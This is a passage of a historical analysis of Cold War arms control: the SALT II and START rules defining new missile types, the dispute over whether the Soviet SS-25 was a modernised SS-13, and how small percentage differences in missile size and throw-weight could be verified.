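Miller wrote of the SS-25 that "the treaty is clear; the evidence is not." He contrasted it with the dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where he found a contradiction in the text of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The text of the five percent rule was good enough for the SS-25 case, but the two governments disagreed about which weights to use. Miller cited the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported the SALT agreements, which had reported in 1984 that American intelligence was less solid on the SS-13 than on newer and more important Soviet missiles.

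Pike and Rich had reached a similar conclusion in March 1984. The United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch weight and throw-weight, so they argued that nobody could call the SS-25 a violation without conclusive evidence that the two missiles differed by more than 5 percent. They accepted that a missile tested in 1983 probably differed significantly from one designed two decades earlier, and that the Soviet Union might have violated the treaty's spirit. They were right about the evidence available in early 1984, but requiring conclusive proof also rewards a government for keeping its old missile's weight secret.

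They partly blamed the American negotiators, who could have specified which Soviet missiles were eligible for modernization. The talks had focused mostly on the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Pike and Rich quoted a high-level official's remark that the United States was going to let the Soviets make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". Carter's officials still expected Moscow to have to choose between a missile like the SS-24 and one like the SS-25, but Moscow was able to build both by calling the SS-25 a modernization of the SS-13.

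Pike and Rich also reported another defense, which some analysts had suggested on the Soviets' behalf. The dimensions of the permitted new type did not have to be final until its twenty-fifth launch, so the SS-25 might technically be an early variation of the SS-24. Pike and Rich dismissed this argument for as long as Moscow itself called the missile an SS-13. The argument would have been hard to sustain anyway, because the treaty limited variation between test flights, and the SS-24 had ten reentry vehicles while the SS-25 had one.

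The same critics argued that the SS-25 posed no real threat. Its mobility made it hard to destroy in a first strike, and with only one warhead it was less useful than a MIRVed missile for carrying one out. The Scowcroft Commission, which Reagan had appointed to study American strategic forces, favored a move toward such weapons on both sides. This is a good reason to doubt that the SS-25 did much harm, but it doesn't affect whether the missile was a new type, because SALT II did not exempt new types that made the balance more stable.

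### What the START data show

The Soviets finally supplied numbers in the Memorandum of Understanding attached to START, which records each side's missiles as of September 1, 1990. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that most entries were one side's declaration, which the other could still question. But both governments had agreed on the throw-weights of existing missiles, which were rounded to the nearest 50 kilograms.

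The memorandum listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25. Multiplying the declared throw-weight of each of the thirteen Soviet missile types by the number deployed, then adding the results, gives 6,626.3 metric tons, which matches the Soviet total in a Federation of American Scientists summary.

The table compares the SS-25 with the RT-2P, the version of the SS-13 that entered service in 1972. All figures except the throw-weights come from the data pages on the RT-2 and the RT-2PM.

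| Feature | SS-13 (RT-2P) | SS-25 | Difference | Within 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | three | three | none | yes (no change allowed) |
| Propellant | solid | solid | none | yes (no change allowed) |
| Length with warhead | 21.3 m | 20.5 to 21.5 m | −4 to +1% | yes |
| Length without warhead | 19.7 m | 18.5 m | −6% | no |
| Missile diameter | 1.95 m | 1.80 m | −8% | no |
| Diameter of first-stage body | 1.84 m | 1.86 m | +1% | yes |
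| Launch weight | 51.6 to 51.9 t | 45.1 t | −13% | no |
| Throw-weight | 600 kg | 1,000 kg | +67% | no |

Length and diameter do not settle whether the SS-25 was a new type. SALT II referred only to "the length" of the missile, and the SS-25 passes the length test with its warhead but narrowly fails without it. The data page on the SS-25 gives a diameter of 1.80 meters for the missile but 1.86 for its first stage, so at least one figure must be wrong or measured differently. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol*, which set size criteria for inspectors, also used 1.80 meters.

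Launch weight points more clearly to a new type. The three fueled stages and payload of the earliest SS-13 add up to about 48.2 tons, and the SS-25 is more than 6 percent lighter. One published launch weight for that SS-13, 46.1 tons, would bring the SS-25 within the limit, but it is almost certainly too low, because the same page lists stage weights that total 47.7 tons before any payload. The exception for missiles with a reduced payload would not have applied, because the SS-25's payload was larger.

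The difference in throw-weight is the hardest to dispute. Allowing for rounding, the SS-25's throw-weight was 56 to 78 percent higher than the SS-13's. The low end assumes 975 kilograms for the SS-25 and 625 for the SS-13. The arms control agency's figure of 50 percent was therefore a little low. According to the RT-2PM data page, the US government claimed that the SS-25 had twice the SS-13's throw-weight. That is too high given the 1990 figures, but it would be about right if the SS-13 carried only 500 kilograms, the weight of the lighter nose cone listed on the RT-2 page.

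Later START data gave the SS-25 a higher throw-weight. The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) lists 367.2 tons of throw-weight for 306 Russian missiles, evidently SS-25s, or 1,200 kilograms each. That is exactly twice the SS-13's declared throw-weight, though a 2005 figure is weaker evidence of the SS-25's throw-weight in 1985.

The two treaties define throw-weight slightly differently. SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's text, defines it as the total weight of the separate parts of the payload. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the annex to START, counts only the last stage's payload unless that stage itself releases the reentry vehicles. In that case, the stage's own weight counts too, measured when the first reentry vehicle or decoy is released. It is hard to see how this difference in definitions could produce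 a gap of 400 kilograms between two missiles that each carried one reentry vehicle.

Range is a more serious complication. The SS-13 could carry a 500-kilogram nose cone 10,000 to 12,000 kilometers, or a 1,400-kilogram one 4,000 to 5,000 kilometers. SALT II did not specify a range at which to compare throw-weights, so the Soviet Union could have used the heavier nose cone to argue that the SS-25 carried less than its predecessor. But with that nose cone the SS-13 could fly at most 5,000 kilometers, short of the 5,500 required of an ICBM, so the heavier load is a poor baseline for a rule about ICBMs.

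The Soviets also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the SS-25's throw-weight in 1990. START required them to cut their total throw-weight by 46 percent, to 3,600 tons, and a higher figure for a missile they meant to keep would have used more of that allowance. Akhromeyev's claim that the Americans had overestimated the SS-25 is therefore hard to reconcile with the figure his government accepted five years later. With a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, the SS-25 could have qualified as a modified SS-13 only if the older missile's throw-weight was at least 952 kilograms.

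Over two decades, Soviet designers raised throw-weight from about 1.2 percent of launch weight in the SS-13 to 2.2 percent in the SS-25. The SS-25, with all three stages made of composite materials, had two-thirds more throw-weight than the SS-13 and weighed some six tons less. An observer who relied on size alone might have missed this gain in efficiency, the most important improvement.

### What followed from the finding

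On June 10, 1985, Reagan announced that the United States would continue to observe SALT II for the time being. But he said that the SS-25 violation "cannot be corrected by the Soviet Union" and reserved the right to build a second new American ICBM in response. Scrapping the deployed SS-25s would not have undone the missile's tests. Miller contrasted this with the Soviets' encryption of telemetry (the performance data that missiles transmit during tests), which they could reduce on their next flight.

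On May 27, 1986 (the Atomic Archive gives May 26), Reagan announced that SALT would no longer limit American forces. He cited two Soviet violations of SALT II, the SS-25 and the encryption of telemetry. A few days later, Weinberger said that the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s. Reagan later wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the "continuing pattern" of Soviet noncompliance was the primary reason for his decision.

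It is harder to judge how much the missile influenced the decision. Reagan also complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet military buildup and slow progress in the arms talks. He had called SALT II "fatally flawed" long before the SS-25 flew, and the treaty would have expired by the time of his decision anyway. The SS-25 gave him a concrete violation of one of the treaty's central limits, which made leaving much easier to justify.

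The Soviet charge that Washington wanted an excuse for its own missiles had some basis. The MX, with ten warheads, was the American counterpart to the SS-24 and the one new type the United States was allowed. The Midgetman, a small mobile missile with one warhead, was closer in purpose to the SS-25 and would have been a second new type. American officials correctly answered that the Midgetman broke no rule, because it was far from its first flight test and the text of SALT II restricted testing and deployment, not design work. But both governments wanted one large missile with many warheads and one mobile missile with a single warhead, and the treaty allowed each only one of the two.

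The United States exceeded the SALT II limits on November 28, 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles. Washington had promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union as long as the threat did not change significantly. The promise set no limit on new types. By September 1990 the Soviets had 288 SS-25s in service, along with 40 SS-13s, the missile that the SS-25 had supposedly modernized.

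## Why did START use different percentages?

START used different percentages from SALT II because governments now had the opposite incentive when classifying a modified missile. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, so a government wanted its modified missile to count as old, as Moscow did with the SS-25. START allowed any number of new types, as long as they were not heavy, and gave each its own warhead count. A government might now want its modified missile to count as new, because the old missile's warhead count would then no longer apply. The negotiators therefore had to make it hard for a missile to qualify as new, and most of the START thresholds are at least twice SALT II's 5 percent.

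### What new status was worth

START limited each side to 6,000 warheads, no more than 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles. To apply these limits, the two governments assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. The treaty calls this attribution. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that a "warhead" in START is only a unit of account, and that the physical object is called a reentry vehicle.

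The parties attributed a number of warheads to each existing type when they signed the treaty, such as three for the American Minuteman III and one for the SS-25. Article V, in the State Department's text of the treaty, bars a government from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number, and from raising that number later. A modified SS-25 therefore could not carry three warheads unless the changes were large enough to make it a new type. A new type received its own number, which could be as high as ten.

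Lowering a missile's number, or "downloading", was also difficult. President George H. W. Bush wanted to restrict it because a government could quickly put the warheads back. START permitted it only for existing types, up to 1,250 warheads on each side. Each side could download two types of its choice, plus the Minuteman III for the Americans and the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, for the Soviets. A government that wanted a lower number for another type might have been tempted to alter the missile slightly and declare it new.

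Bush argued in his June 1991 *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev* that letting missiles qualify easily as new types would leave open "a clear path to evade START limits". He added that the two sides would constantly quarrel over the boundary between existing and new missiles if they could not verify it. He proposed the principle that a new type must be "genuinely new and verifiably different from any existing ballistic missile."

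New status brought restrictions as well. A launcher for a new type had to be unable to launch any other type, so a government could not put a new missile in a silo that still worked for the old one. Downloading also limited how many warheads later missiles could have. If a government had cut the number for one of its ICBMs (other than the Minuteman III) from ten to six, none of its new ICBMs could have more than six.

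### The forty percent rule

A new type's warhead number was normally the largest number of reentry vehicles it had flown with. Simulated releases counted too, so a missile that released three reentry vehicles and went through the maneuvers for releasing two more had a warhead number of five.

A government could still cheat the count by testing a large missile with only a few reentry vehicles. The missile would then be assigned a low number, and the government could keep the spare capacity for a crisis. According to a White House fact sheet, one purpose of the rules on new types was to prevent such undercounting.

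The forty percent rule therefore set a minimum. It takes 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divides that by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on the type, and rounds down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle:

- 40 percent of 1,200 kilograms is 480 kilograms.
- 480 divided by 100 is 4.8.
- The missile counts as at least four warheads, even if it has never flown with more than one.

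A heavier reentry vehicle lowers the minimum. At 240 kilograms the division gives exactly two, and the minimum is one because the treaty uses the nearest integer *smaller* than the result. To count as a single warhead, this missile therefore needed a reentry vehicle of at least 240 kilograms, a fifth of the throw-weight. For existing missiles with one reentry vehicle and an aiming device, SALT II had banned reentry vehicles lighter than half the throw-weight, while START allowed lighter ones but counted the unused capacity as additional warheads.

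If reentry vehicles took up two-thirds of the 1,200 kilograms, the missile would have room for eight, twice the minimum. The government could not legally test or deploy it with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. Still, the rule only reduced the danger of a sudden increase in warheads.

The rule had one exception, for new types that carried several reentry vehicles in a front section "of a fundamentally new design". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the parties defined such a design mainly by what it could not have. For example, it could not have a separate device that released reentry vehicles toward one target after another, as most MIRVed missiles did. Such a missile would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had been tested with until the treaty's joint commission decided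 whether the forty percent rule applied. Each side could have no more than two such types.

### The definition

The State Department's text of START's definitions annex lists the features that could make a missile a "new type". Unlike SALT II's rule, START's covers submarine-launched missiles as well as ICBMs.

| Feature | Change that made a missile new under SALT II | Change that made a missile new under START |
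|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | any | any |
| Propellant of any stage (liquid or solid) | any | any |
| Launch weight | more than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | more than 5% | 10% or more, in the missile without its front section or in the first stage alone |
| Diameter | more than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, in the first stage |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% | an *increase* of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length |

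As in SALT II, one difference was enough to make a missile a new type, although the throw-weight test has two parts. Decreases counted for every feature except throw-weight. A government could make throw-weight appear to fall just by flying the missile with a lighter payload, which is probably why the negotiators counted only increases.

START was much clearer than SALT II about which missiles a new one had to be compared with. A new type had to differ from every previously declared type, but not necessarily in the same feature. Suppose a government had declared three ICBMs. The first has two stages, the second uses liquid propellant, and the third has three solid-fueled stages and a launch weight of 50 tons. A three-stage, solid-fueled missile weighing 60 tons would be new because it differs from the first in its number of stages, from the second in its propellant, and from the third in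 its launch weight. If it weighed 54 tons and its other measurements were close to the third missile's, it would not be new, even if it was very different from the other two.

Under the throw-weight test, the 21 percent and 5 percent differences both had to be from the same earlier missile.

The baseline was thus a list of declared types, and each new type joined it. When a government withdrew a type from service, its measurements stayed in the treaty's data so that later missiles could be compared with it. But the list omitted a few old missiles that the parties planned to use only for space launches, such as the American Titan II and the Soviet SS-9. If either government had tested one of these with reentry vehicles again, it would have counted as a new type even though it dated from the 1960s.

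START avoided another argument over the SS-25 by listing it and the SS-13 as separate existing types. The SS-25's lower launch weight would still have made it a new type under the START thresholds when compared with the later SS-13. Its large increase in throw-weight, the strongest evidence against Moscow under SALT II, would have counted only if the first stage's length had also changed by 5 percent.

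### What the thresholds measured

According to the American commentary, the parties meant to require "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing," before a missile could count as a new type. Designers can change a missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, far more easily than the motor at its base. This explains why the rules focused on the first stage, usually the largest and heaviest part of a missile, and why the length test left out the front section.

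The definition also prevented a country from lengthening the first stage simply by adding an empty section between two stages. It counted essentially only the length of the solid rocket motor or, in a liquid-fueled missile, the combined length of the propellant tanks.

The lower threshold for diameter makes sense geometrically, although the negotiators may have had other reasons for it. As with a silo, widening a stage adds volume faster than lengthening it by the same percentage. A 5 percent increase in diameter adds 10.25 percent to the volume (1.05² = 1.1025), about the same as a 10 percent increase in length. Either change makes room for about a tenth more propellant.

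Higher thresholds also let an existing missile change more without counting as a new type. A 50-ton missile could grow to almost 55 tons under START, compared with 52.5 tons under SALT II. The Americans could accept this for most missiles because the number of warheads did not rise with the weight.

For the Soviet SS-18, however, the incentive had not changed. START banned new types of heavy ICBM, so Moscow would want any improved SS-18 to count as an existing type. In *Memorandum From Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council Staff* (September 1990), Kanter warned Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, that the American definition of new types would give the Soviets "a free ride" on further upgrades. He thought Washington needed at least a Soviet promise not to increase the missile's launch weight or throw-weight. The treaty includes that promise, with no percentage allowance.

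### Variants and prototypes

Under SALT II a missile was either old or new. START added a middle category, the variant, for a missile that differs noticeably from others of its type without being new. The threshold is 3 percent in any dimension, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, the text of the understandings attached to the treaty. For a missile whose first stage was originally 10 meters long, the categories work like this:

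- At 10.2 meters, the government may declare a variant but does not have to.
- At 10.4 meters, it must declare one.
- At 10.6 meters, the missile is still a variant, unless its throw-weight has risen by 21 percent or more, in which case it is a new type.
- At 11 meters, it is a new type whatever its throw-weight.

A variant remained part of its type and gained no right to carry more warheads. The category let a government tell the other side about a visible change without reopening the question of how many warheads the missile had. It also made small differences matter less, since a government no longer had to pass off a missile that was 4 percent longer as unchanged. But the 3 percent threshold applied only to dimensions, so a government could improve the propellant or lighten the casings without declaring a variant.

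START also had a separate status, "prototype", for new types still in development. A prototype had no attributed warheads or throw-weight yet, had flown no more than 20 times, and had no deployed launchers. It did not count toward the main limits, so a government could alter or cancel it before it did. In exchange, the government had to keep prototypes away from submarine bases and from the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. The American Midgetman, the small mobile missile that Moscow had complained about in 1985, was a prototype when the two presidents signed the treaty.

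### How throw-weight came back

The two sides first agreed on a definition that did not include throw-weight. The Soviets then pressed hard to add it, and the Americans resisted because they doubted it would identify missiles that were really new. The Soviets wanted a small increase in throw-weight to be enough to make a missile a new type, while the Americans wanted to require a large one. This reversed their positions in the SALT II talks, where the Americans had wanted the tighter limits.

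In his June letter, Bush conceded the principle and offered to treat a missile as new if its throw-weight was at least 30 percent greater than its predecessor's and its first stage differed in length by at least 5 percent. About a week later, in *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*, Gorbachev accepted the length condition but proposed 15 percent for throw-weight, and suggested that the two sides look for a figure between 10 and 30 percent.

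The table shows what each figure would have meant for a missile like the SS-25, with a declared throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms.

| Proposal | Increase required | Throw-weight needed for new status |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, at an earlier meeting in Houston | 5%, then 10% | 1,050 kg, then 1,100 kg |
| Soviet, June 1991 | 15% | 1,150 kg |
| American, June 1991 | 30% | 1,300 kg |
| Treaty | 21% | 1,210 kg |

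Gorbachev argued that without a throw-weight test, a country could develop a missile for existing launchers that differed from its predecessor only in throw-weight, and it would count as the old missile. If an existing missile could gain almost a third in throw-weight, he wrote, it might be able to carry a third more warheads than its attributed number, and the forty percent rule would not apply because the missile was not new. He also argued that satellites and other national technical means could verify a 15 percent increase.

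An American commentary on Gorbachev's letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991), called such arguments "spurious". That was too dismissive, because Gorbachev was describing a danger that Bush also saw. Bush opposed extensive downloading because it left missiles able to carry more warheads than the treaty counted. But the low threshold Gorbachev wanted would also have let Moscow legally test and deploy a heavier missile with more reentry vehicles than the old one, since the heavier missile would have counted as new. This would have made it easier to add warheads to a single-warhead missile like the SS-25.

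Bush seems to have suspected such a motive. His letter said that the criteria should not accommodate missiles under development that one side would rather not treat as existing ones. He named no missile, but the Soviet Union was working on a successor to the SS-25 that became the Topol-M. The final throw-weight rule also has a special clause about the SS-25.

### Twenty-one percent

The American commentary on Gorbachev's letter said that Washington needed "at least 20–25 percent" and predicted that it could get that much. By July 14, 1991, Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, had settled every issue, including downloading, except throw-weight. The Los Angeles Times' *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports* described the throw-weight dispute as unexpected. Two days later, according to the paper's *Optimism Grows Over Prospects for Completing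 START Pact This Week* (1991), a senior White House official put the chances of finishing the treaty that week at no better than even because the issue mattered so much to the Soviets.

The two sides settled it on July 17, when Gorbachev came to lunch with Bush in London. The Soviets brought new language, Baker and Scowcroft thought it acceptable, and technical experts approved it by telephone that afternoon. Bush said at a press conference that nobody had won or lost (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). When reporters asked what the two sides had agreed on, he referred them to Scowcroft.

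The published letters, telegrams and press accounts do not explain why the figure was 21 percent and not 20 or 22. It lies between the two June offers and just inside the range American officials had wanted. Two successive increases of 10 percent also give 21 percent, since 1.1² is 1.21, and SALT II's 32 percent limit on silo volume had come from a similar calculation. There is no evidence that the negotiators reached 21 percent this way.

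The letters show that the Soviets asked for throw-weight to be a criterion, and the Americans conceded it in exchange for a higher percentage and the condition about the first stage. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* incorrectly present the inclusion of throw-weight as a Soviet concession.

Bush mentioned "ranges of missiles" among the details the experts had to check. SALT II set no range for comparing throw-weights, so a government could have raised a missile's measured throw-weight just by testing it over a shorter distance. Under START, a government that claimed an ICBM was a new type had to demonstrate its throw-weight over at least 11,000 kilometers, or at least 10,000 if the missile could not fly that far.

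The special clause removed the 10,000-kilometer option for any missile claimed to be new in relation to the SS-25. The SS-25 had already carried its maximum throw-weight more than 10,000 kilometers. A nearly identical missile tested at exactly 10,000 kilometers could have carried more, so some of the required 21 percent increase in throw-weight would have come from the shorter flight.

### From submarine to silo

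The negotiators changed the definition again shortly before the signing. The old American wording required a new ICBM to differ from all existing ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs). The final wording compares ICBMs only with ICBMs and SLBMs only with SLBMs. Linton Brooks, the American negotiator in Geneva, reported on July 27 in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991) that the change had surprised some people in Washington.

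Brooks thought that the Trident II, an American submarine missile, could now count as a new type of ICBM if the United States deployed it on land, even if it was identical to the version at sea. He did not expect the Soviets to exploit this. He had taken part in two attempts to design a common missile for land and sea, and both proved unworkable at the design stage.

The official American commentary rejects his reading. Under START, once a single missile of a type has been placed in a submarine or fired from one, every missile of that type is an SLBM. If the United States put a Trident II in a silo, all Trident IIs would therefore be both SLBMs and ICBMs, and the missile in the silo would still belong to a type already declared. It would keep its warhead number, and the ban on testing it with more reentry vehicles would still apply.

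This argument assumes that the missile in the silo is still of the old type, which a government that wanted it to count as new would deny. Brooks's reading is closer to the wording of the definition, but the official reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a government that moves an unchanged missile from a submarine to a silo has not built a new one.

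## How could a difference of a few percent be measured?

Under SALT II, each side had to estimate the size of the other's missiles from a distance. The two governments agreed on how many weapons each had in every category, but they did not exchange the missiles' lengths, diameters or weights. Under START, they declared those figures, put the missiles on display and handed over recordings of test flights. This mattered because a 5 percent limit is of little use when the observer's measurement errors are larger than 5 percent.

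### What an outsider could see

Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology at Ohio State University, and his research associate Kenneth Watman wrote *SALT II: Verification* (1979) for a mock Senate hearing on the treaty. According to the paper, the best American satellite cameras had a resolution of six inches to a foot from 100 miles away, though clouds and turbulence usually made it worse.

A foot is about 1.5 percent of the length of a 20-meter missile, but 17 percent of a diameter of 1.8 meters. Analysts can often locate an edge more precisely than the resolution suggests, especially with several pictures, but length was still much easier to measure than diameter. The satellite also had to photograph the missile in the open. Silos hid missiles from view, and a missile like the SS-25 traveled in a canister, which gave only an upper limit on the missile's size.

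The United States tracked missiles in flight with radars in Turkey, on Shemya in the Aleutian Islands, and on ships and aircraft near Kamchatka. It had just lost its stations in Iran. Analysts could infer a missile's size and shape from its path and acceleration. Ships near the impact area could detect the weight of a reentry vehicle and how strongly the air slowed it.

Analysts could not read launch weight or throw-weight from a photograph. They could estimate launch weight from the missile's volume and propellant density, but any error in the dimensions carried over into the estimate. Telemetry was a better source because it included readings from inside the missile. Milburn and Watman gave the example of fuel flow, which helps analysts calculate range, launch weight and throw-weight.

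In a hypothetical example of such a calculation, a missile's last stage burns 3,000 kilograms of propellant above the atmosphere at constant thrust, and the acceleration from that thrust rises from 20 to 60 meters per second squared. Because the thrust is constant, three times the acceleration means a third of the mass, so burning the propellant took the missile from 4,500 kilograms to 1,500. If the empty stage accounts for 500 of those, the throw-weight is 1,000 kilograms. An analyst who thought the empty stage weighed 550 kilograms would get 950, an error as large as the entire 5 percent difference SALT II allowed.

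### A limit narrower than the error

Senator Gordon Humphrey, an opponent of SALT II, doubted that American intelligence could measure such small differences. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, Humphrey (1980) wrote that American uncertainty about the volumes of existing Soviet ICBMs was "reportedly" around 10 percent, and asked how anyone could verify a 5 percent change from such a baseline. He also complained that the treaty used the SS-19 as the upper limit for light missiles even though the two sides had not agreed on figures for its launch weight or throw-weight.

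His other evidence was the time it took to measure the SS-19. The Soviets reportedly first tested it in early 1973, and American intelligence was not confident enough of its size and throw-weight to question Moscow until early 1975. This was before the Soviets coded their telemetry on a large scale and the United States lost the Iranian stations. But the difficulty of measurement may not explain the whole delay, since Humphrey also accused the White House of withholding intelligence about possible Soviet violations for months at a time.

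The comparison of 10 percent with 5 percent was also not quite right, because SALT II limited a missile's length and diameter separately, not its volume. A missile that grew by 5 percent in both would gain almost 16 percent in volume, and an error of 10 percent in volume can come from errors of only about 3 percent in both length and diameter. Humphrey's objection is stronger for launch weight, which rises roughly in line with volume.

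The table uses invented errors to illustrate the problem. It assumes that analysts measure an old and a new missile independently, with the same standard error (the typical size of a random error) for each, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The first result is for identical missiles, and the second is for a new missile that is really 10 percent heavier.

| Standard error of each measurement | Identical missiles appear more than 5% apart | A missile 10% heavier appears within 5% |
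|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% of the time | 22% of the time |
| 3% | 24% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The errors in the two measurements combine, so if each has a standard error of 10 percent, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 14 percent (10 times the square root of two). A 5 percent limit is about a third of that. SALT II made the problem worse by treating a difference in any one feature as enough to make a missile a new type. With four features, each measured independently with a 10 percent standard error, two identical missiles would appear to differ by more than 5 percent in at least one feature 99 percent of the time.

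A careful government would ignore small apparent differences. To keep the chance of a false accusation to no more than one in twenty when two missiles were identical, it would have to wait for an estimated difference of about 28 percent in the feature it was checking. The treaty's limit would still be 5 percent, but the other side could go well beyond that without much risk of an accusation. The 67 percent difference in throw-weight that the Soviets later declared between the SS-13 and SS-25 would have exceeded even the 28 percent threshold.

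Some errors do less damage. If a radar makes every missile look 10 percent too large, the ratio between two missiles' sizes stays correct. Averaging repeated tests also reduces random errors. But neither fact helps much with a baseline as old as the SS-13, because analysts have to compare results from different instruments and cannot observe the old tests again.

Milburn and Watman answered this kind of criticism a year before Humphrey's article. They argued that verification only had to be good enough to deter violations that mattered militarily, and that its purpose was "not to win technical, legal points." A secret missile program would have to escape notice in development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of detecting the program at each stage, the program would get through all four undetected only about 6 percent of the time.

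This is a good argument about secret missiles if the chances of detection at each stage are independent. It helps little with the new-type rule. The Americans easily detected the SS-25, but detecting a missile, even four times, does not show whether its throw-weight has risen by 4 percent or 6.

### Coded telemetry

Since telemetry was the best evidence on weight, encrypting it was the easiest way to hide a change. SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry from its tests unless doing so impeded the other side's verification of the treaty. It did not say which signals had to stay readable, or who decided whether encryption impeded verification. In *SALT Shakers*, Steven Miller called the treaty "maddeningly vague" about this and wrote that it left each superpower to judge for itself.

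According to Miller, both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt. The United States also did not want to reveal what its intelligence services could do. A more precise rule would have required the Americans to list the readings they needed, and from that list the Soviets could have worked out which signals the Americans could intercept and interpret.

By 1980 Humphrey was alleging a violation, citing aerospace industry reports that the Soviets had encrypted more than 70 percent of the telemetry from a January test of their new Typhoon submarine missile. The new-type rule did not cover submarine missiles, but SALT II banned heavy ones, so the missile's weight still mattered. The share encrypted is poor evidence for or against a violation, though, because the unencrypted part could contain everything needed to calculate the weight, and encrypting just 5 percent could be enough to hide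 the fuel flow.

Miller thought there was little doubt that the Soviets had encrypted much more since 1981. The Reagan administration protested that this interfered with verification. The Soviets answered that their practice was consistent with the treaty and asked for more specific charges. The administration then faced the same difficulty as the American negotiators had, because a specific charge would have named the missing readings. The two sides might have worked out a practical standard over time in the joint commission, but by then the Soviets would not discuss SALT II there.

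START replaced the vague clause with a near-total ban on encryption. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information* allowed a government to encrypt signals only in tests of missile types no longer in service, plus two tests a year of one existing type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. It could never encrypt data about how the stages worked, which are the most useful data for estimating weight.

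Each side also had to give the other side tapes of all the telemetry from every test flight, at first within 50 days and later within 65. The two sides demonstrated the equipment needed to play the tapes and supplied it to each other. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Special Topics* describes Russian units that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, used to process the Russian tapes.

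The tapes came with a description of the data format, but the testing side had to identify only some of the readings, including those needed to calculate the missile's acceleration and the times when it released its reentry vehicles. The testing side also had to supply a record of acceleration throughout the powered flight, with at least five values per second and a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared. For the invented last stage, errors of 0.1 meters per second squared at the beginning and end of the burn would change the calculated throw-weight by no more than about 15 kilograms, or 1.5 percent. The analyst would still need good figures for the propellant and the empty stage.

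START did not require a government to install any particular instrument on its missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary, says that if nobody had measured the acceleration, the testing side still had to provide a record based on its engineers' estimates. It describes this as unlikely.

### Missiles on display

START also let inspectors measure the missiles themselves. Each side had to exhibit one missile of every type and variant, usually both the assembled missile and a separate first stage. The first exhibitions were due within 240 days of the signing, well before the treaty entered into force.

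The host chose the site and pointed out where on the missile it had taken its own measurements. The inspectors measured at the same places, and an inspector and an escort signed the results. The host also took the photographs, normally with its own camera, which had to point at right angles to the missile. These rules protected secrets unrelated to size and ensured that both sides measured the same thing. In the SS-25 dispute, by contrast, "the length" could have meant the missile with or without its warhead.

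The US State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs* shows that the two sides adapted the exhibitions to individual missiles. The Soviets did not have to assemble an SS-13, but they had to show its first stage separately and its upper two stages as a unit. They could show an assembled SS-25 without propellant, but its separate first stage had to contain propellant. If a side claimed that a solid-fueled missile was new because of its length, the missile also had to contain its propellant, probably to make it harder to pass off an empty extension as a longer motor.

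A measurement was normally acceptable if it came within 3 percent of the declared figure, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, another official American commentary. This tolerance was loose for the 5 percent threshold on first-stage diameter, but much less of a problem for the 10 percent thresholds. If two missiles had the same diameter and a government overstated one by 3 percent and understated the other by 3 percent, both figures could pass inspection, even though the declared diameters would differ by about 6 percent. However, the inspection report also included the inspectors' own measurements, which would show that the diameters were the same.

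If a government claimed that a missile was new because its first stage was longer or shorter, it also had to exhibit the first stages of the older missiles used for comparison, unless inspectors had already confirmed their length. The Americans had lacked such data on the SS-13. The requirement also put the burden of proof on the government that built the new missile, which was reasonable because under START a government usually wanted its missile to count as new.

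### Weighing a missile

Likewise, if a government declared a new type because its launch weight had changed, the other side could weigh both the new missile and the older one. But START did not specify how to weigh a loaded ICBM. It required the two sides to agree on a method by December 1996, two years after the treaty entered into force.

The parties removed that deadline a few weeks before it was due. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 38* (1996) instead allowed one year from whenever one of them proposed a method, which implies that they had not yet agreed on one. In a list of the commission's agreements published by the US Department of Defense, which runs from Number 3 to Number 55, no other title mentions weighing missiles. The parties may therefore have had the right to weigh missiles, the most direct check on launch weight, without ever agreeing on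 how to do it.

START defined launch weight as the greatest weight of a fully loaded missile of that type in a flight test. Even weighing a missile on a scale might not have given this figure, because that missile could have been carrying less than the heaviest one that had flown.

### Throw-weight at a set distance

The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* specified what a government had to count as throw-weight. It left verification to national technical means, with help from telemetry, rather than direct weighing.

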